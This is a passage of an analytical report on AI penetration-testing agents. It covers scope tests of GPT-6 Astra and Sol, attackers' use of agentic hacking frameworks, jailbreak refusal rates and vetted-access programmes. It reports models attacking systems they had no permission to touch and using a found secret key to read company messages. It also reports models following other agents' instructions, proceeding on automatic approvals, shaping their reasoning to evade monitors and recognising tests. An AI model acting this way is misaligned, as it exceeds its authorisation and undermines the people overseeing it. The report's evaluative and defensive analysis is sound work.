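OpenAI has since tested whether its newer models stay within limits. GPT-6 Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, although a different internal model from the same family was involved in the 19 July activity on OpenAI's own network.

The most relevant test uses some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks. OpenAI planted a second flag in a nearby system that the agent had no permission to attack, and made it much easier to get than the real one. The test measures how often an agent tries to get the planted flag when it can't solve its assigned task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of this and several related tests.

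| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted system, first version | 55.4% | 0% |
| Attacked the planted system, September version | 59.6% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left by unknown agents | 52% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Received a serious flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra also solved 1.3% of the assigned tasks legitimately in the planted-system test, so it hadn't stopped attempting them. OpenAI says it built no training exercises to resemble this test, though it does penalise cheating in other tasks. If so, Astra has learned something more general than how to pass this test. Published rates for Sol vary, and OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48% for what seems to be the same test, but the gap between the models is large enough that the discrepancy hardly matters.

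OpenAI points out that the test covers only two planted services and an unusual kind of task, and that a rate of zero doesn't prove that Astra would stay within every limit. The comparison is also limited because GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only a small share of the activity in July, and OpenAI has not published a score for the research model that did most of it. The test therefore shows an improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, but not how Astra compares with the research model.

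The models did less well on ordinary coding work. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. In one case, Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read company messages, although the user had only asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol was. A penetration testing agent finds credentials constantly, so a security firm should check this behavior especially carefully.

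AISI's own test gave a more worrying result. It simulated difficult security challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%), including attempts to slip malicious code into software that other people maintain. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

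The 95% Wilson intervals are about 9.5% to 15.2% for the first figure and 0.1% to 1.4% for the second, so chance can't explain the difference. Clear instructions made the behaviour about 30 times rarer. Clients of agent-based testing services should therefore insist on a written list of what is forbidden as well as what is allowed. Even a rate of 0.4% would mean about four violations in every thousand runs, which supports the network-level blocking that Yu and colleagues recommend.

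In the runs most likely to go out of scope, Astra always considered the limits in its reasoning but often exceeded them anyway. It asked for permission in 81% of cases but sometimes continued after receiving only automatic replies. Similarly, an agent at OpenAI accepted another agent's message as authorisation. Requests for approval are a useful control only if the harness makes the agent wait for a person to answer.

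All of AISI's runs took place in a simulation, and Astra often suspected this. If it attacked only when it correctly judged that the targets were fake, the 12% figure would overstate the real danger. But Astra could also mistake real targets for fake ones, since models in earlier incidents had wrongly described real systems as simulated. AISI is still studying how much this affects the result.

The good results are also harder to interpret because the models' reasoning sometimes included the possibility that the task might be a test. In the simulated coding work, this happened in 9.6% of Astra's runs, compared with 2.8% of Sol's. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found such reasoning in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning level. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

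Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told the models to control the form or content of their written reasoning, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%, for reasoning of similar length. Astra could sometimes avoid OpenAI's monitors when instructed to, and its reasoning contained less evidence of misconduct even without such instructions. A monitor designed for one sabotage test caught nearly every attempt when it could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. For a security firm, the log of an agent's actions on the network is therefore probably more reliable than the agent's explanation of them.

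## Misuse by attackers and limits on access

Attackers now use AI penetration testing tools in real break-ins. On 1 December 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous incidents" of this kind at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI among the tools. OpenAI and Anthropic try to limit misuse of their strongest models by vetting the people who use them for offensive security work. This probably gives defenders a few months' head start, but it doesn't stop an attacker who combines a free tool with a downloaded model.

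### Testing tools in real break-ins

All five tools are harnesses, and the user generally has to supply the model. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought the open-source CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and withdrew it two months later, saying that attackers around the world were increasingly using AI testing tools, including this one. The company deleted the project from the code-sharing site GitHub, but users had already made more than 1,300 copies there, and some independent copies stayed online, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

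The number of copies is a poor measure of misuse, because many people copy a project and never run it, and the count excludes downloads to private machines. Still, anyone who wanted the tool had plenty of time to get it.

CyberStrikeAI came with a warning to use it only on systems the user owned or had permission to test. A penetration tester's contract sets the same condition, but nobody checked whether CyberStrikeAI's users met it. ThreatBook now offers a closed version with more features to verified businesses only, so it had a commercial reason as well as a security one to end the free version.

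The Hacker News reports that, according to the security company Kaspersky, attackers broke into educational organisations in Africa and Latin America and used CyberStrikeAI once they were inside. They went from reconnaissance to full control of the central system that manages a network's accounts and machines.

Google's threat analysts and its incident response unit, Mandiant, described similar intrusions in *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), published on 30 October. In mid-November, Google reported that PentAGI and Cairn had been used against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Amazon has linked Cairn to break-ins at several Asian universities, where the attackers may have used it to discover a previously unknown flaw (Greig, 2026, *CISA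 responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

The same November report from Google describes what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. The system, which the analysts named "exploit_agent", found flaws, wrote exploits and used them without human direction at any stage. Data on one of its servers suggested that its targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google attributes the operation to Russian speakers because the code contains comments in Russian, which is fairly weak evidence because anyone could have written them.

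Italy's cybersecurity agency observed a campaign that used another tool, DeepSeek Harness, to run six agents, one of which coordinated the others. The agents worked in parallel without human help and compromised large numbers of systems within hours, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026).

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September, then closed the accounts and warned the victims it could identify.

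Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at about four to six important decisions in each operation. That percentage measures the amount of work, not its importance. People chose the targets and decided when to go further, much as the testers surveyed by Yu and colleagues set an agent a goal and supervise it.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported login details that didn't work. Anthropic regarded these false reports as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

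Anthropic could see the campaign in unusual detail because it ran on the company's own service. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic's account for leaving out the technical evidence that outsiders would have needed to check it. The attackers also gave the model a false purpose for the work. A conversation alone is not enough to establish reliably whether a system's owner has agreed to a test, which is one of the main arguments for checking customers' identities instead.

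The campaign was exceptional for its time. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* reports that attackers in early 2025 used AI mainly to save time on tasks such as writing code and deceptive emails. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. SiliconANGLE reported that as late as September 2026, Google had seen no fully autonomous attack systems used on real targets. Google's next report, two months later, included exploit_agent. Some attackers may have run such systems earlier without anyone noticing, but the trend toward more autonomous attacks is clear.

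### What incident reports can measure

These reports prove that misuse happens but can't show how common it is, because investigators see only some attacks and recognise AI in only some of those. CISA declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's cases, activity involving Google's Gemini model and the group's other research. Those sources don't cover victims who never hired Mandiant or attackers who ran an open-weight model on their own hardware.

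The number of recognised cases is

recognised cases = actual cases × share that investigators recognise.

Suppose investigators recognise 10 AI-run intrusions in spring and 40 in autumn. There may have been four times as many intrusions, or investigators may have become four times as likely to recognise one. The second explanation is plausible for late 2026, because agencies and security companies had just spent weeks publishing descriptions of ARTEX and similar tools.

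The tools that investigators recognise most easily may not be typical either. Google found that the new systems gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces. A careful group working slowly with a private harness would be much harder to identify, and its attacks might never be counted as AI cases.

Early figures can also change quickly. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced its first cases on 24 November 2026, and the attackers had gained access in every attack it then knew of, according to its *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. Three days later, *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026) reported a total of five cases. Three were attacks on infrastructure operators, and two of those had succeeded. Victims are more likely to notice and report a successful attack than a failed one, so the first cases in any country will probably make AI agents look more reliable than they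 are.

Broader counts may group unlike cases together. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* lists seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, but it combines deliberate attacks with cases in which an AI system escaped its containment. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, thinks it safe to assume that every attacker uses AI in some way, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. He may well be right, but his claim would also cover an attacker who only asks a chatbot to translate an email.

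It's even harder to know what attackers would have done without AI. CISA says the tools add speed and scale but don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. The head of Switzerland's cyber agency similarly told The Next Web that an agent can't get into a system that has no flaw. Human attackers would therefore have taken over some of the victims' unpatched servers anyway, perhaps later. If a group breaks into 40 organisations with an agent and would have broken into 25 by hand, AI accounts for 15 of the break-ins, although all 40 count as AI incidents.

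Some figures suggest a large effect from AI. Incident response firms told Reuters at the end of November that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, Greig reports. Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from a monthly average of about 11 earlier in the year and 8 in 2025. However, neither set of figures separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and the August count covers only one month. Canadian officials dealt with incidents in which attackers took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems. These incidents are better evidence of speed, though skilled people can sometimes be fast without AI.

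The FBI also warns that ARTEX helps people with little skill, and Italy's agency makes the same point about the campaigns it observed. But Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that although the tools are free, criminals are still working out how to run them. He said some on Russian-language forums are asking for tutors or offering to work unpaid to learn. Gray expects a larger change if someone sells access to a ready-made service, as criminals already do with ransomware.

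This evidence is of little use for judging the risks of training models on offensive security material. The attackers behind exploit_agent combined frontier models with models on their own machines, and other attackers are looking for models with weak or no refusals. A break-in involving Cairn or PentAGI is therefore not evidence that specialised training played a part.

### Daybreak and Project Glasswing

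OpenAI calls its restricted access program Daybreak. Since August 2026, it has had two tiers, which differ in the models they offer and the work they allow.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Models | General-purpose models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Safeguards | OpenAI removes the system-level cyber filters; the model's own refusals remain | The model has also learned to refuse less |
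| Intended work | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit work, penetration tests and red team exercises |

Most penetration testers would probably want Red. Sol still refuses nearly all of the most sensitive requests under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95% of them.

Individuals and organisations both have to apply, and OpenAI controls access through identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. Identity checks tie an account to a known person or company. An attestation records what the customer has promised, which could matter in court because American and British law both depend partly on what a person knew or intended. Monitoring is meant to catch customers who pass the checks and then misuse the model. Since 1 September, OpenAI has also required individual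 customers to log in with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in.

None of these checks can establish that a network's owner has agreed to a particular test. OpenAI mostly leaves that to customers, advising them to specify the authorised systems and actions and to enforce those limits with permission settings. It also encourages Codex users to turn on automatic review of risky actions. Since most of the assisted testers in Yu and colleagues' trial went out of scope, this advice would be more useful as a requirement.

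Companies without access to a model can hire a company that has it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme whose members include IBM, the testing company NCC Group and the security company CrowdStrike. The partner agrees the limits of the work with its client, runs the model and reviews the findings, and the client never gets direct access. OpenAI therefore has fewer customers to check. But each partner holds details of many clients' weaknesses, so anyone who stole or misused a partner's account could do a lot of damage.

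In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic decided against a general release. The organisations were to find and fix flaws before other developers' models caught up. Glasswing is of little direct use to independent penetration testers, but their clients benefit whenever one of these organisations fixes software the clients run.

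### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide how much protection a model needs. In the framework's cybersecurity category, a model counts as High if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating either a complete attack on a reasonably well-protected target or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

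A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI set out when it published its assessment of GPT-6 Astra in September:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working exploits, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

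The two levels differ mainly in how well protected the target is and how much humans help. The Critical conditions leave room for judgement, since OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or how much protection makes a target "hardened".

OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold after testing it on benchmarks and asking experts to assess it. In the expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

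Astra did less well in Irregular's tests, where it had no success against fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible if the targets differed, and a developer this uncertain has good reason to choose the more cautious rating. The Critical rating brought stronger requirements during development as well as before release, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's training and launch while it worked on those requirements.

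The safeguards had to address both misuse by criminals and the risk that Astra would go beyond its instructions. For the second risk, OpenAI added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task ends, which could leave a penetration test half finished and its clean-up undone.

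To address the first risk, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably and to be more cautious with accounts that seem risky. The company measured the improvement with jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's refusal rate was higher, at 98%, on sensitive requests, which were not designed to get past its safeguards.

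In other words, the share of jailbreak requests that succeeded fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by almost four-fifths. That is a substantial improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. Repeated attempts may also draw attention to the account. But skilled testers have found ways past the safeguards on leading models, so a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee that a model will block misuse. OpenAI therefore also uses filters, reviews activity afterwards and closes accounts.

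At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with Daybreak Blue customers to follow. The Critical rating doesn't rule out wider use, or even a more specialised model such as GPT-6 Cyber.

### When safeguards stop the defenders

The most common complaint about refusals and filters is that they stop legitimate testers. Security researchers complained to OpenAI about persistent refusals even from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model meant for them. OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks, as well as work with no obvious connection to security.

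Even an accurate filter will block many legitimate requests if misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are malicious, and a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 malicious requests and 999 legitimate ones, so about 92% of the requests it flags are legitimate. The real rates are unknown, and the share of malicious requests is probably higher in security work than elsewhere. But a developer that wants to catch nearly all misuse will struggle to avoid this problem with filters alone.

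The main response is vetted access, which lets a provider relax its filters for customers whose identity it has checked and keep them on for everyone else. This seems better than blocking or trusting everyone. GPT-5.6-Cyber completes more requests, which suggests that approved testers get a much more useful model.

The reply is weaker for people who can't easily get approval. A large consultancy has lawyers, references and a named contact at OpenAI. An independent researcher may have none of these, and neither may a small testing firm in a country where the provider has little experience checking identities. If the provider approves them too slowly, some defenders are worse off than criminals, who can run a copy of CyberStrikeAI the same day. The partner programme helps the small firm's clients, who can hire a partner instead, but the firm loses their business.

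### How long the head start lasts

Restricted access also works only while the restricted models are better than the ones anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

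AISI measured the gap by finding an older closed model with about the same score and comparing release dates. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its simulated company networks, including The Last Ones.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
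| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than a closed model released seven months earlier, so the headline range slightly understates how far it trails closed models. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so their true gap may be slightly smaller.

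Safeguards did little to stop the models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but its refusals did not last. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who cares more about attacking many targets than about succeeding against any one of them might prefer the cheapest model even if access to the best one were unrestricted.

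If the same gap of four to seven months held for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. This projection is rough, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the sudden jump it saw in April with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. With the same gap, an open-weight equivalent of those two models would have appeared between August and November. The open-weight model Kimi K3 doesn't appear to be one, because it never ran its own code on an ExploitBench target, but one benchmark isn't enough to be sure.

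Defenders may gain less time than open-weight models take to catch up with a closed model, because that period starts at the closed model's release and many defenders get access later. If open-weight models catch up in four months, a security firm that waits two months for approval gains only two months.

An attacker may not need to wait for a better model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which only Claude Mythos completed a break-in to a live network, but the gap closed when the testers gave the other models a cheap harness. This is one test by one consulting firm, though it is consistent with the large effect that a separate planner had in Incalmo. If such a harness can make up for a weaker model, restricting access to stronger models limits only part of what an attacker needs.

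Supporters of restricted access can reply that a delay of a few months is still valuable. A software company could find a serious flaw in April and repair it in May, before a downloadable model can find it. Restriction also keeps the decision reversible. A provider can close an account, improve a filter or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, just as ThreatBook couldn't recall CyberStrikeAI.

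I find this reply convincing for newly discovered flaws but much less so for old ones. A patch protects only the customers who install it, and many take months to do so. Switzerland's cyber agency now wants organisations to install critical updates within 24 hours. CISA gives the familiar advice to install updates promptly, expose fewer systems to the internet, separate parts of the network and require stronger logins. Those measures work against an agent no matter which model it runs on, and they would probably have prevented more of the November break-ins than tighter rules for Daybreak would have.

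Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital or government agency that can't send details of its network to an outside company can run such a model on its own machines. AISI recognises this benefit. It suggests combining several partial protections during training, testing and release, and doesn't argue for a ban.

### Whether vetted access has helped

Most of the evidence that vetted access helps defenders comes from the companies that provide it and their customers. The strongest examples are flaws that an outside party has confirmed. OpenAI told Google about two flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber found in Chrome's V8 engine, and Google issued a fix and a public identifier for a high-severity vulnerability. The fix also protects people who don't use Daybreak. But OpenAI's own researchers made the discovery, so it demonstrates the model's abilities without showing what happens when outside customers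 get access.

Customers' praise is weaker evidence, because OpenAI chose which comments to publish and many of its partners sell services based on the models. A fair test would compare organisations that received access with similar ones still waiting for it, and measure how many serious flaws each group fixed and how quickly. OpenAI could run this test fairly easily if it admitted some qualified applicants in random order.

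The rise in breaches last autumn doesn't prove that restricted access has failed either. Daybreak's two tiers had existed for only about three months, and there might have been more breaches without them. The figures also combine organisations that had access with the far larger number that did not.

Leakage to attackers is even harder to measure. Google found that exploit_agent used frontier models, so some attackers can reach strong models, but Otto doesn't identify those models or explain how the attackers got access. They may have used ordinary public accounts. CISA's alert names the harnesses but not the models, and a harness leaves more recognisable traces on a victim's network than a model does.

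Providers are well placed to tell whether attackers are using vetted accounts or bypassing them, because they hold the account records. They could publish how many vetted customers they have, how many they have suspended for misuse, and how many approved accounts have been stolen or shared. An outside auditor could check the figures without learning the customers' names. The figures would miss any misuse that the monitors didn't detect, but they would still show which route attackers are taking.
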